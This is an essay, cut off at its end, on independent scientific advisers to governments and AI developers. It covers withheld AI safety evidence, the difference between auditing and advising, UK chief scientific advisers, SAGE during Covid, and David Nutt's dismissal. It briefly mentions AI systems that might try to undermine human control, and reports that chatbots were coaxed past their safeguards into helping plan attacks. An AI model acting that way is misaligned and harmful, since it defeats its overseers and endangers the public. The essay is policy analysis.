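# Independent scientific advisers to AI developers and governments on safety evidence

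## What a standing science adviser does

A standing science adviser is a person or committee with a continuing appointment to give scientific advice to a government, a department or a company. Unlike an expert hired to answer one question, a standing adviser stays for a series of decisions and can notice when this year's evidence contradicts last year's. Britain has had a government chief scientific adviser, a senior scientist who advises the prime minister and cabinet, since 1966, and the holder contributes to a classified assessment of national risks and its public version, according to the Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser*.

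A standing science adviser matters most when one organisation holds evidence about a danger, other people would bear the harm, and the holder cannot or will not publish the evidence. Developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are often in that position. They hold safety evidence, meaning test results, incident records, training records and internal analyses that bear on whether an AI system could cause serious harm. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) noted that most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the leading companies, and that no one outside them, including governments, could verify the results. Outsiders have since gained some access, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products, which rarely reveal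 whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Outsiders also face a delay, because companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, according to Inc. Russia's (2026) account of a letter from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models.

### Why safety evidence goes unpublished

Some of the reasons for keeping evidence back are good and some are not:

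- Publication would help an attacker. Investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, got information useful for planning an attack out of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. The office withheld the prompts and methods that had beaten the safeguards, as MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reported.
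- The evidence is classified, or draws on something that is. Only governments can test for national-security risks, the UK government argued, because the tests require "very sensitive knowledge".
- It is a trade secret. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, counts redactions for intellectual property (passages cut from a document before publication) among the obstacles to publishing everything behind an outside investigation.
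- The holder shared it under a non-disclosure agreement or a similar contract. Developers usually grant access on bespoke terms that the public rarely sees, and they can influence what the outsider publishes and when, according to Brundage and colleagues.
- Ministers or managers control communications. The US government's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research, and its officials recently received a request to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.
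- It is embarrassing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) never released a finished study of weaknesses in AI systems, reportedly to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration, as The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* recounted. A participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report existed and never came out.

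It is hard for outsiders to tell why a government withholds information about safety testing. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release, but it would not disclose the contents or who had seen them, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, the White House told a handful of firms that it would not release the text, and did not respond when Semafor asked why. The results of the government's evaluations are not public either, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. The administration later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

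There may be a sound security reason for this secrecy. A Semafor column, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, points out that a government would want to keep what it learns about offensive cyber capabilities private, but concedes that nobody approves medicines or cars by secret tests. Readers without access to the documents cannot tell whether the motive is security or a wish to avoid criticism. The basic case for giving an adviser access is that someone who had read the documents could tell, and could say so publicly without disclosing their contents.

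Cotra would instead have outside investigators publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that readers can form their own view on the hard scientific questions and need only trust the investigators not to lie. Publication also lets competing companies learn from one another and exposes investigators who are lazy or too friendly. Brundage and colleagues reply, in effect, that transparency is not enough, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expert judgment to interpret. The two positions are closer than they look, since Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. Her argument is strong against secrecy from habit or embarrassment, but much weaker against withholding a working method for getting attack plans out of a chatbot. When evidence of that sort is withheld, readers have to rely on someone else's judgment of it.

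### Adviser, evaluator, auditor, regulator

"Independent oversight" can mean any of four jobs. An evaluator produces evidence by testing a model or examining a developer's practices, and reports the findings. An auditor checks a claim against a standard. An adviser explains to a decision-maker what the evidence means and how far to trust it. A regulator has the power to demand documents, order changes or keep a product off the market.

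The GAO tests show why interpreting results is a job in itself. Investigators obtained usable information from each of the four chatbots in less than 12 hours. According to MeriTalk, GAO agreed with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that the results were a snapshot, came from too few trials to be statistically significant, and gave no basis for ranking the chatbots. The investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. A minister could fairly conclude that a skilled and persistent person can get past the safeguards, but not which company's safeguards are weakest. Someone has to explain this to the minister, and because the methods are withheld, it has to be someone who has seen them.

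Auditing needs a claim precise enough to check and a standard to check it against. In frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define it, a third party uses non-public information to rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet has the technical or organisational means to do so.

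Cotra doubts that auditors have what they need to audit the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. She argues that companies' claims are too high-level to verify or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. If she is right, an "audit" of that risk is really an evaluation followed by advice, and calling it an audit implies more certainty than anyone has. Her objection is weaker for information security, where auditors have had standards for years.

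In practice, bodies combine these jobs. The UK government set up AISI as an evaluator, said it was "not a regulator", and gave it no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Its evaluations were not pass/fail tests, and it would never designate a system as safe. By late 2026 the institute was also briefing the prime minister on growing risks and preparing international standards for discussion, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, so it was advising and helping to write the rules. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, may also test, check and advise in the same week.

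An adviser who also runs the tests knows their weaknesses, but may be slow to tell a minister that the tests were poor. An adviser who needs a company's goodwill to run the next round also has a reason to keep the advice mild.

### What makes advice usable

Correct advice can fail to influence decisions. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) explains why with an example. A scientist advising one decision-maker has to find out what that person needs to know, or the advice will be of no use. If a second scientist gives conflicting advice, the decision-maker has to choose whom to believe. When a second decision-maker with different concerns joins them, the argument turns to whose questions the scientists took up and whether the process was fair.

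Each step adds a quality that advice needs. Relevance, which the researchers call salience, means that the information bears on a choice the user faces and comes in time for it. Credibility means that the user finds the information scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Legitimacy means that the user sees the process as unbiased and fair to the people with a stake in it. The group's journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), concluded that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work when they raise all three at once. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on warning the public about eruptions, the article drew on more than 30 case studies.

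Strength in two of the qualities does not make up for a serious lack of the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was meant mainly for the countries in the biodiversity convention, but they had little interest in the questions it took up and largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few scientists and perspectives from those countries.

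These qualities also conflict. Involving decision-makers in the work makes it more relevant but can make it look politically biased, while excluding them does the reverse. The dispute over CAISSI is about this conflict. Some critics told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could lead to altered or muted findings, while others thought the same ties might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, and both could be right.

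Credibility is especially hard to establish when the evidence is secret. Most people cannot assess technical evidence themselves, so, as Cash and colleagues observe, they judge it by how the experts worked, who took part, and whether the organisation has been right before. Other specialists can check public evidence on everyone's behalf, but outside specialists have to judge secret evidence the same way the public does. A track record is also hard to build if neither the predictions nor the outcomes are published. An adviser on secret evidence therefore has to be unusually open about everything else, such as funding, methods and what the evidence's holder refused to show.

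The framework came from work on water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries. These subjects have little in common with classified test results, so the framework is better treated as a checklist than as a law. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* has since applied it to standing committees.

### Setting out options or arguing for one

How far an adviser should go beyond the evidence is a separate question. The political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes an honest broker, who sets out the options, from an issue advocate, who argues for one of them. *Devaluing Science* (Adler, 2007) quotes his definition of the broker's aim, which is "to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice" so that the decision-maker can choose by their own preferences and values. If tests showed that a new model finds software flaws faster than anyone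 can repair them, a broker would tell the minister the likely consequences of a full release, a release to vetted security firms and a delay. An advocate would argue for the delay.

Pielke (2007), in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, calls open advocacy a noble role in any democracy. He objects to stealth advocacy, in which scientists claim only to report the science while using its authority to push a choice. Stealth advocacy is harder to detect when the evidence is secret. If an adviser says the test results leave no alternative to a delay, readers who cannot see the results cannot separate the finding from the adviser's preference.

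It may not be possible for anyone to be a pure broker. Pielke has accused even the IPCC of stealth advocacy, according to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology. In a later essay, Pielke concedes that the role is very difficult for one person, since everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant, and he recommends committees. Committees are harder to use when the information is secret, because every extra member must be cleared and trusted. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, for instance, the British chief adviser had to rely on a smaller circle of experts with security clearance, according to the Institute for Government.

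Pielke also accepts that the right role depends on the situation, and that an expert should behave differently when a tornado is approaching than when advising on abortion law. People who think an AI catastrophe is close will say their situation is like the tornado. They may be right, but an adviser who takes that position should openly call it advocacy.

### Five questions about any adviser

An adviser's credibility, relevance and legitimacy depend a good deal on the terms of the appointment. Five questions help identify those terms.

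1. Who appoints and removes the adviser? An adviser whom the recipient can dismiss at will takes a risk with every unwelcome finding. CAISSI's director lost the job within days of getting it in April 2026, and the successor resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press.

2. Who pays? Future employers count as well as present ones. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, planned to go on chairing ARIA, a public research funder, after taking a senior role at Anthropic. The committee chair who wrote the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) called this a clear conflict of interest. For auditors, Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods between industry and audit jobs, and ways of paying that make the auditor less dependent on the company under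 audit.

3. What may the adviser see? A legal right to documents is worth more than an invitation, which the holder can withdraw. AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported.

4. Who decides what is published? The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026, and the public could read the letter a day later because he had asked for its publication. A prime minister who disliked the letter might have made no such request.

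5. Must anyone answer? A duty to respond is a rule that whoever receives advice must say publicly whether they accept it and, if they do not, why. The chair's letter about ARIA asked the minister to reply within two weeks and gave notice that she intended to publish the response. Without a duty of this kind the recipient can thank the adviser and do nothing, and nobody outside will learn whether there was a reason for rejecting the advice or whether anyone read it.

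## Chief scientific advisers in British government departments

Britain's standing science advisers work inside the government they advise. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser heads the Government Office for Science. Most ministries have their own chief scientific adviser (CSA), as do the three devolved governments and several public bodies, such as the Met Office. In May 2026 the government's list, *Chief Scientific Advisers*, included 23 people besides Angela McLean, who became Government Chief Scientific Adviser in April 2023. More than 70 committees and councils of outside experts also advise departments, according to the Institute for Government.

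John Beddington, who held McLean's post from 2008 to 2013, described it as "a conduit for advice rather than a single opinion". No statute defines the job, so a prime minister could narrow it without asking Parliament.

### Appointment and reporting lines

Departments choose their own advisers, McLean told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), though she helps to find candidates and likes to sit on the appointment panel. She said the department has to want that particular person there because "an expert adviser is a very annoying thing, is it not?" The drawback is that a department can pick someone it expects to be agreeable.

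The advisers' outside careers limit that risk, because someone with a university post to return to has less to lose from an argument with a minister than a career civil servant has. The government's *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their Officials*, updated in March 2025, says an adviser should usually be a distinguished scientist or engineer from outside government, whose authority comes from knowledge and standing among other scientists. Advisers stay for about five years, and some continue their old job part-time. Lucy Chappell, the health department's adviser, told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that she spends a fifth of her time as a professor of obstetrics.

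A departmental adviser reports to the permanent secretary (the department's top civil servant) or another senior manager, and has what McLean called a dotted line to her. She helps set the advisers' objectives and review their performance, and meets them as a group every week. She reports to the cabinet secretary and, according to the Institute for Government, also to the prime minister. She told peers in the Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024) that her office belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for "pay and rations" but is independent of it. An adviser who has annoyed their department therefore has a senior ally outside it, though the department remains their employer.

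A department on the list may not have a working adviser. The science department, which is responsible for AI policy, was created in early 2023 but did not get its own CSA, Chris Johnson, until mid-2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Defence was still recruiting a CSA, and Tamsin Mather was covering half the job in two days a week. The ministry had earlier removed nuclear duties from the post because of what Mather called a nationality conflict with the previous holder, so even a chief adviser may be unable to see some of the evidence. At the Treasury, the director general for growth counts as the CSA. McLean agreed with the committee's chair that this official helps the other advisers deal with the Treasury and does not give it scientific advice.

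### How an adviser challenges a policy

Officially, a CSA performs an "independent challenge function". The adviser is supposed to make sure that the scientific evidence behind a policy is robust and relevant, and can go directly to the secretary of state, other ministers and the officials drafting the policy. The guidance recommends a seat on the department's executive board "where appropriate", which lets an adviser hear about proposals while they are still easy to change.

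An adviser with concerns about the department's science raises them within government, first with managers in the department and then, if necessary, with McLean. The Government Office for Science's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010), which followed the dismissal of the drugs adviser David Nutt, set up a similar internal procedure for outside advisers. They take complaints to the departmental CSA, who can pass serious ones to the government chief adviser.

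The clearest success in the advisers' evidence is the cancellation of a procurement called Morpheus. Mather told MPs that the defence CSA and a committee of outside scientists had stopped it because it would not have delivered what the forces needed. The committee's scientists have security clearance and, in McLean's words, know "really quite a lot about defence". Advisers without access to the requirements and technical plans could hardly have made that case.

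Earlier guidance had described the departmental adviser as a "licensed dissident". In 2025 the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked three departments' advisers whether the label fitted, and none of them embraced it. Johnson said it made him slightly uncomfortable. Mather preferred "critical friend", though she added that advisers had sometimes had to give uncomfortable advice, and Chappell agreed with her. None of them described a case in which a minister had overruled them. There may have been no such case, but serving officials also have good reasons not to mention one to a parliamentary committee.

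Advisers often have management duties as well. Chappell is chief executive of the National Institute for Health and Care Research, which funds medical research, and is responsible for three directorates with 370 staff. The defence adviser manages a research budget of about £500 million. Controlling money gives an adviser influence that a purely advisory post would lack, but it also gives the adviser programmes to defend and makes it harder to be a detached critic of the research they have funded.

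### Access to ministers

How often advisers see ministers varies widely. During the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, David King, then the government's chief adviser, met the prime minister at least once a day for six weeks, according to the Institute for Government. McLean told MPs in July 2023 that she had not met the prime minister alone in her first three months, though she had attended cabinet for a discussion of AI and he had come to a meeting of his science council. When asked, she said it would be "a great idea" for the chief adviser to attend cabinet every week.

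By January 2025 her access looked better. She had seen the prime minister in mid-December, was due to see the chancellor the following week, and met the science minister, her predecessor Patrick Vallance, about once a fortnight. She believed she would get a meeting with the prime minister if she asked. Johnson had seen a minister four days before the hearing, and Chappell had seen hers the previous week. Mather had not seen a minister since starting in October, but had not asked to.

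Access to a minister also doesn't guarantee access to what the minister knows. Chief advisers see a lot that outsiders do not, but departments still decide which papers to send them. In 2023, when the government was negotiating Britain's return to Horizon, the European research programme, McLean told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that she knew about as much as anyone could read in the newspapers. Nobody had asked her to help. She spoke to the government's AI officials almost daily, yet had been unable to find out when they would respond to the consultation on their AI white paper.

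### What the advisers may say in public

Chief scientific advisers are civil servants and keep most of their advice confidential, but they publish some reports, speak to the press and answer questions in Parliament. King led the public explanation of the foot-and-mouth response. McLean and Vallance had submitted four reviews of technology regulation by July 2023, and McLean said that the government had so far accepted every recommendation in them. The government had wanted these recommendations, however, so its acceptance of them is weak evidence of how it treats unwanted advice.

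Government scientific advice on AI has been partly public and partly secret. For the government's safety summit in November 2023, McLean's office wrote an appendix to the main paper on risks. She told peers, in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), that the main paper was a sort of call to arms and the appendix "a piece of honest brokerage". The appendix covered the range of expert opinion, from people who thought that truly dreadful things might happen to people who could see no pathway to them. She attributed this range partly to a lack of evidence. Work on what hostile groups might do with the technology went on "behind wires", so outside specialists could not challenge it as they could the appendix.

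Advisers can mildly criticise policy when Parliament questions them. McLean said in 2023 that it would have been "very encouraging" if the new biological security strategy had been better resourced. She also told peers that she was not completely happy that the government was doing enough about election misinformation. She suggested a public information campaign, specifying that this was her personal opinion and not her office's.

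It is less clear what advisers may do when ministers reject their advice. Greg Clark, who then chaired the Commons committee, asked McLean whether the government's reply on AI regulation would have her confidence. "I can advise them," she said. "They get to say what they want to say." He then asked whether the public had an interest in knowing her advice if ministers ignored it. She agreed that public interest was "a very important consideration", but did not commit to publishing anything. In 2024 Lord Drayson asked whether McLean's office published its advice on weak points in the supply chain for engineering biology. She told the Science and Technology Committee that the office published it internally, but "not necessarily always externally".

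### BSE and the case for openness

Britain had already seen the danger of managing a scientific risk by reassurance. Vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in British cattle in 1986. In 1989 a government working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood judged that the disease was most unlikely to affect people, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if that judgement was wrong. Ministers and officials kept repeating the judgement and overlooked the warning. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the probable cause of a new and fatal brain disease in humans.

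A public inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in October 2000. It found that the government had not lied. Officials sincerely believed the risk was remote, but they played down the uncertainty because they were anxious to prevent an alarmist over-reaction. When the link to human disease came out, the public felt betrayed and trusted official statements about risk less. Phillips concluded that governments should admit uncertainty and that advisory committees should publish their advice and reasoning. A code of practice telling scientific advisory committees to work openly followed in 2001.

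The Southwood warning is the part most relevant to private advice. If the public had been as familiar with the advisers' doubts as with their reassuring conclusion, ministers would have found it much harder to quote only the conclusion.

### SAGE in 2020

This openness did not extend to emergencies. In a serious crisis, the government's emergency committee, COBR, can ask the chief adviser to convene the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a temporary group of officials and outside specialists whose membership depends on the crisis. SAGE is meant to give ministers a single, coordinated account of the science. The chief adviser takes that account to COBR, which therefore relies heavily on one person's summary of a meeting that may have been divided.

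SAGE began discussing Covid-19 in January 2020. The government released some of its papers in March, but not the minutes or a list of participants. In April Vallance, then chief scientific adviser, told MPs that officials had withheld the names on security advice, to protect the scientists and shield them from lobbying. He said the names and minutes would be published once SAGE had stopped meeting on the emergency. Later that month the Guardian revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief political adviser, had been attending. The government published a list of participants on 4 May and the first minutes on 29 May, more than two months after the first national lockdown began.

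The fear for the scientists' safety was reasonable, since some later received threats and abuse. But it did not justify withholding the minutes, which could have been published without names. Secrecy also damaged SAGE's legitimacy, because once people knew that Cummings had attended, they could not check the minutes to see whether he had influenced the advice.

On the day the government published the list, King launched a rival group called Independent SAGE, which held its meetings in public and streamed them online. It had no official access, so it worked from published data, but it could speak freely about ministers. That summer it called for Britain to try to eliminate the virus, which made it an open issue advocate in Pielke's terms. Its name was a problem because casual listeners could mistake its recommendations for official advice. Still, its scientists could both explain the evidence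 to journalists and the public and criticise the government, which Vallance could not easily do.

Ministers repeatedly said they were "following the science", which suggested that the evidence alone determined their decisions. SAGE could estimate how far closing schools would slow infections, but whether that was worth the lost schooling was a political judgement. Ministers who attributed the whole decision to the scientists could also blame them for it later.

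The scientists did not see every policy that affected the epidemic before it was announced. In August 2020 the Treasury's Eat Out to Help Out scheme paid half the cost of restaurant meals, up to £10 a head, from Monday to Wednesday. Vallance told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in 2023 that he had learned of the scheme when it was announced, and that he would have advised that it was likely to increase transmission. Rishi Sunak, the chancellor responsible, replied that restaurants had already reopened under an agreed plan, and that the advisers had had almost a month to object between the announcement and the start. Both accounts can be true, but an adviser who learns of a policy from its announcement has to ask a minister to retreat in public, which is much harder than asking for changes to a draft. The dispute also shows a weakness in relying on private objections, because years later the two sides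 still disagreed about who should have spoken up.

### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published her findings on political decision-making on 20 November 2025. She summed up the response as "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*). Dunton (2025) reports in *Covid Inquiry* that all four UK governments failed to appreciate the scale of the threat in early 2020, and that the failure to act sooner could have caused more than 20,000 deaths.

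Ministers are not solely to blame for that, because some of the early advice was mistaken. The BBC reported that key advisers admitted they had underestimated how fast the virus was spreading and overestimated their ability to control it. Vallance said the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could apply restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave over the summer. The plan rested on that belief until mid-March 2020.

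Publishing SAGE's minutes earlier might have exposed the error. In mid-March more than 200 scientists at British universities signed an open letter calling for stricter measures. They had reached the right conclusion without seeing the minutes, which would have let them challenge the specific assumptions that Vallance later said were wrong.

The inquiry criticised the slogan "following the science" in a passage that East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduced. It found that the slogan gave the misleading impression that ministers based their decisions solely on SAGE's advice, and that this may have contributed to the hostility and threats some experts suffered. Advice on the economic and social effects of decisions was much more opaque than the scientific advice, and the inquiry found little evidence that decision-makers had received substantive economic modelling. By late 2020 the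 public could read SAGE's minutes but had nothing comparable from the economists, so the scientists seemed to have more influence over decisions than they did.

Several of Hallett's 19 recommendations concern who gives the advice. She wants SAGE to recruit experts openly, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025), which would help with another criticism the inquiry heard, that the group's advice was too narrow. She also wants the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments to send representatives to SAGE from the start of an emergency. Northern Ireland's chief medical officer should become an independent adviser with no managerial responsibilities in the health department, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Core UK decision-making and political governance*. Similar reasoning would count against combining advice and management, as several of the London posts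 do.

Adding members would not help much if the group then reported only a consensus view. In 2023, to help spot risks, McLean had asked the chairs of departments' science councils to send her each member's worries unfiltered, even those the rest of the council thought ridiculous, because unusual worries tend to disappear when a committee agrees on a common position.

### The defence of private advice

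There is a serious case for keeping advice private. An adviser who expects it to reach the newspapers may leave out an early worry that is hard to prove, and a minister who expects the same may stop asking or ask someone more discreet. Parliament accepted a version of this argument in the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which allows departments to withhold material if its release would be likely to inhibit "free and frank" advice and the public interest does not favour disclosure. Privacy also makes it easier to drop a bad purchase or rewrite a policy, because doing so is less embarrassing when nobody outside has heard the objection.

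SAGE's later experience is some evidence against the strongest version of the argument. On 21 September 2020 the group advised ministers to consider immediate measures, including a short national lockdown known as a circuit breaker. Its members gave this unwelcome advice even though they knew by then that their minutes would be published. The minutes came out on 12 October, and the public learned that ministers had not imposed the circuit breaker. The three-week delay left time for private argument while still allowing the public to hold ministers to account for the result.

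SAGE's experience in one emergency does not settle whether publication makes advisers more cautious. Its minutes recorded a collective view without attributing remarks to individuals, which gave members some protection. Most were also academics whose careers did not depend on a minister. A lone departmental adviser lacks that protection and may need the same minister's cooperation for five years, so fear of publication could well make that adviser more cautious.

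The argument that secrecy lets advisers speak candidly is strongest before the minister decides. After that, the adviser can no longer influence the decision privately, and secrecy mainly protects the minister from having to explain it. Secrecy did not protect good advice on Eat Out to Help Out, because nobody had asked for any.

It is hard to say how well the system works, because most of the evidence comes from the advisers themselves. They are free to tell a committee about Morpheus years later, when the purchase has been abandoned and the ministry is content with the result. If another adviser gave an equally good warning and a minister ignored it, the record may still be unpublished in a department's files. The system gives advisers unusually good access, and judging by the cases that have become public, they probably prevent some mistakes. But they have no dependable way to tell the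 public that a minister has rejected their advice.

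## Advisers who contradicted their governments: David Nutt and Anne Glover

Two advisers who publicly disagreed with official policy lost their posts. David Nutt, a psychiatrist who studies how drugs affect the brain, chaired the British government's expert council on illegal drugs until the home secretary dismissed him in October 2009. Anne Glover, a molecular biologist, was chief scientific adviser to the president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, until her post lapsed in 2014. Outsiders could compare the public advice of Nutt's council with what ministers did, but Glover's case is much harder to judge because her advice to the president was not public.

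### The drugs council and its advice on cannabis

The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 requires the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs to keep the misuse of drugs under review and advise ministers on measures to prevent it, whether or not they have asked. The home secretary must consult the council before changing the controls on a drug but need not follow its advice. The home secretary also appoints the members, usually for three years, according to the council's *Annual Report Accounting Year 2009*. Members are unpaid. The Home Office did not control the council's advice, but it supplied the staff and a budget of £152,000 in 2009–10.

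The council's disputes with ministers were mostly about how drugs should be classified. The Act sorts drugs into classes A, B and C, which determine the maximum penalties. For possession, these are seven, five and two years in prison respectively. The government moved cannabis from B to C in 2004. In 2007 the home secretary asked the council to reconsider the classification because of public concern about stronger strains and mental health. Michael Rawlins, then the chair, wrote to the prime minister in January 2008 to complain that, according to press reports, ministers were prejudging the outcome.

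The council reported that year that cannabis was harmful and probably had a weak causal link to psychotic illness, but that it belonged in class C. Nutt (2009) explained the reasoning in *Estimating drug harms*. Cannabis smokers were about 2.6 times as likely as non-smokers to have a psychotic-like experience, while tobacco smokers were 20 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. To prevent one episode of schizophrenia, the government would have to stop about 5,000 men in their early twenties from ever using cannabis.

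Jacqui Smith, the home secretary, accepted all of the council's 21 recommendations except those on classification, and cannabis went back to class B. She cited public perception, policing priorities and the need to err on the side of caution where the harm was in doubt. None of these reasons required her to dispute the council's science, but her appeal to public perception was weaker than it sounds. In a poll of about 1,000 people for the council, 58% wanted cannabis in class A or B, but 68% wanted the penalty for possession to stay at the class C level or be removed, so many people apparently wanted a stricter classification without the penalty that came with it.

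Ecstasy followed the same course. The council recommended moving it from class A to class B, and the government kept it in A.

### Ecstasy and horse riding

In January 2009 Nutt published *Equasy*, a short satirical article in the Journal of Psychopharmacology that described a dangerous addiction and then revealed it to be horse riding. He cited an estimate of one serious adverse event in every 350 exposures, and more than 100 road accidents a year (quoted in Reason's *Just Say Neigh*). McCredie's *A rational drug debate* (2011) put the equivalent figure for ecstasy at one acute injury in every 10,000 uses. On those numbers, a ride is nearly 29 times as likely to cause a serious injury as a dose of ecstasy.

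Both figures are rates per occasion. They leave out long-term harm and depend on knowing how often people ride or take ecstasy, and illegal drug use is hard to count. The comparison is good enough to show that the immediate danger of ecstasy is within the range that society tolerates in a sport, but the exact ratio is not very reliable. The comparison also can't settle what the law should be, since people may reasonably value riding more than ecstasy.

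Nutt said he wrote the article partly because newspapers gave a distorted picture of drug deaths. In Scotland in the 1990s, they reported 26 of the 28 deaths in which ecstasy was a possible factor, but only one of 265 involving paracetamol. He had also grown tired of politicians who told him that nobody could compare a legal activity with an illegal one. When he asked them why the drug was illegal, they said that it was harmful. Smith forced him to apologise for the article in February 2009, as Corbyn (2009) reported in *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal*.

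### The lecture and the dismissal

Nutt gave a lecture on drug harms at King's College London in July 2009, after discussing it with the Home Office. Much of it covered the evidence on cannabis, but he also argued that Smith's precautionary reasoning devalued evidence, that alcohol and tobacco should be discussed alongside illegal drugs, and that using the Act to send political messages damaged drug education. He said the scientists had won the intellectual argument about ecstasy but not the decision.

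The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, which had invited Nutt, published an edited version at the end of October, as its director, Garside, recounted in his *Open letter to the Home Secretary*. Alan Johnson, who had succeeded Smith that June, dismissed Nutt on 30 October, saying he had lost confidence in Nutt's advice.

Johnson denied that he had punished Nutt for his views. He wrote to the Guardian that Nutt "cannot be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy". He told the Commons that Nutt's role had been "to advise rather than criticise Government policy", according to The Independent's *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson*. In a letter quoted in Politics.co.uk's *Johnson: I did not mislead the House*, he listed the lecture, a paper, an article, a press release and a series of media appearances as evidence of a campaign. The concern is real because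 ministers will not think aloud in front of an adviser who may later attack them on television, and the public may not know whether the chair of a government council is speaking for the government.

Nutt replied that he had stayed within his job, which was to help the government and Parliament do the right thing about drugs and health. He told Corbyn that if he and his council thought the government was being ambiguous about a drug's toxicity, he said so, because it was "a significant health and science issue". He also asked what kind of independence a committee had if the home secretary could sack any member "at the whim".

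Johnson was right that the lecture went beyond evidence. The risk of psychosis is a scientific finding, but the complaint that politicians misuse the Act is an opinion about policy, which makes Nutt an open issue advocate in Pielke's sense. However, the Act obliged the council to recommend measures, so no chair could do the job without taking positions on policy. Johnson was really objecting to a chair who kept defending a recommendation after a minister had rejected it, which the Act does not forbid. Evan Harris, the Liberal Democrat science spokesman, said that Johnson had confused an unpaid, part-time chair with a full-time adviser in the civil service. I think this is the decisive point against Johnson's reasoning, though not against his legal power to act on it.

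 A civil servant accepts limits on public comment in return for a salary and a place inside the department, and Nutt had neither.

Two council members, the chemist Les King and the pharmacist Marion Walker, resigned in protest. Three more left after a meeting with Johnson on 10 November, bringing the number who had quit over the affair to five of the 31 members, according to Corbyn (2009) in *Government seeks to patch up relations with scientists*. The council's annual report lists seven departures that autumn besides Nutt's, without giving reasons. Because of these departures, a group on new psychoactive drugs lost its chair and another committee had to take over its work. A group on people who take several drugs at once suspended its outside work until it could find a new chair.

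The science minister, Lord Drayson, and the government's chief scientific adviser, John Beddington, disapproved of Nutt's dismissal, according to Krebs (2009) in *Reefer madness*, but Johnson did not reverse it. The Conservative opposition supported Johnson. Its science spokesman, Adam Afriyie, later argued that ministers should be free to sack academic advisers even if they "just don't like them", as Corbyn (2010) reported in *We 'just don't like them' is adequate reason to dismiss advisers*. In *Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor Nutt's Resignation?* (2009), the think tank Civitas rejected both the charge that Johnson had suppressed free speech and the warning that scientists would refuse to serve as advisers.

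After Johnson dismissed him, Nutt kept his university chair and set up an independent committee on drugs in early 2010. That November he and two colleagues published a ranking in the Lancet that put alcohol above heroin for overall harm. The dismissal ended his formal role in drug policy but gave him a much larger audience.

### The Principles of Scientific Advice to Government

In the week after the dismissal, 28 senior scientists signed proposed rules for the treatment of independent advisers. David King, the former government chief adviser, declined to sign. He objected to a rule requiring ministers to explain publicly why they had rejected advice, because he thought it could deter them from asking for any. He also thought advisers should not explicitly criticise ministers for ignoring them.

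The government published its own draft principles in December 2009, and the drugs council told Drayson that they were inadequate. The council objected most to a clause that asked advisers and government to "work together to reach a shared position", since independent advisers have to reach their position without asking whether ministers will like it. It also wanted a promise that ministers would not prejudge advice, as they had over cannabis. The final Principles of March 2010 dropped the clause and included the promise.

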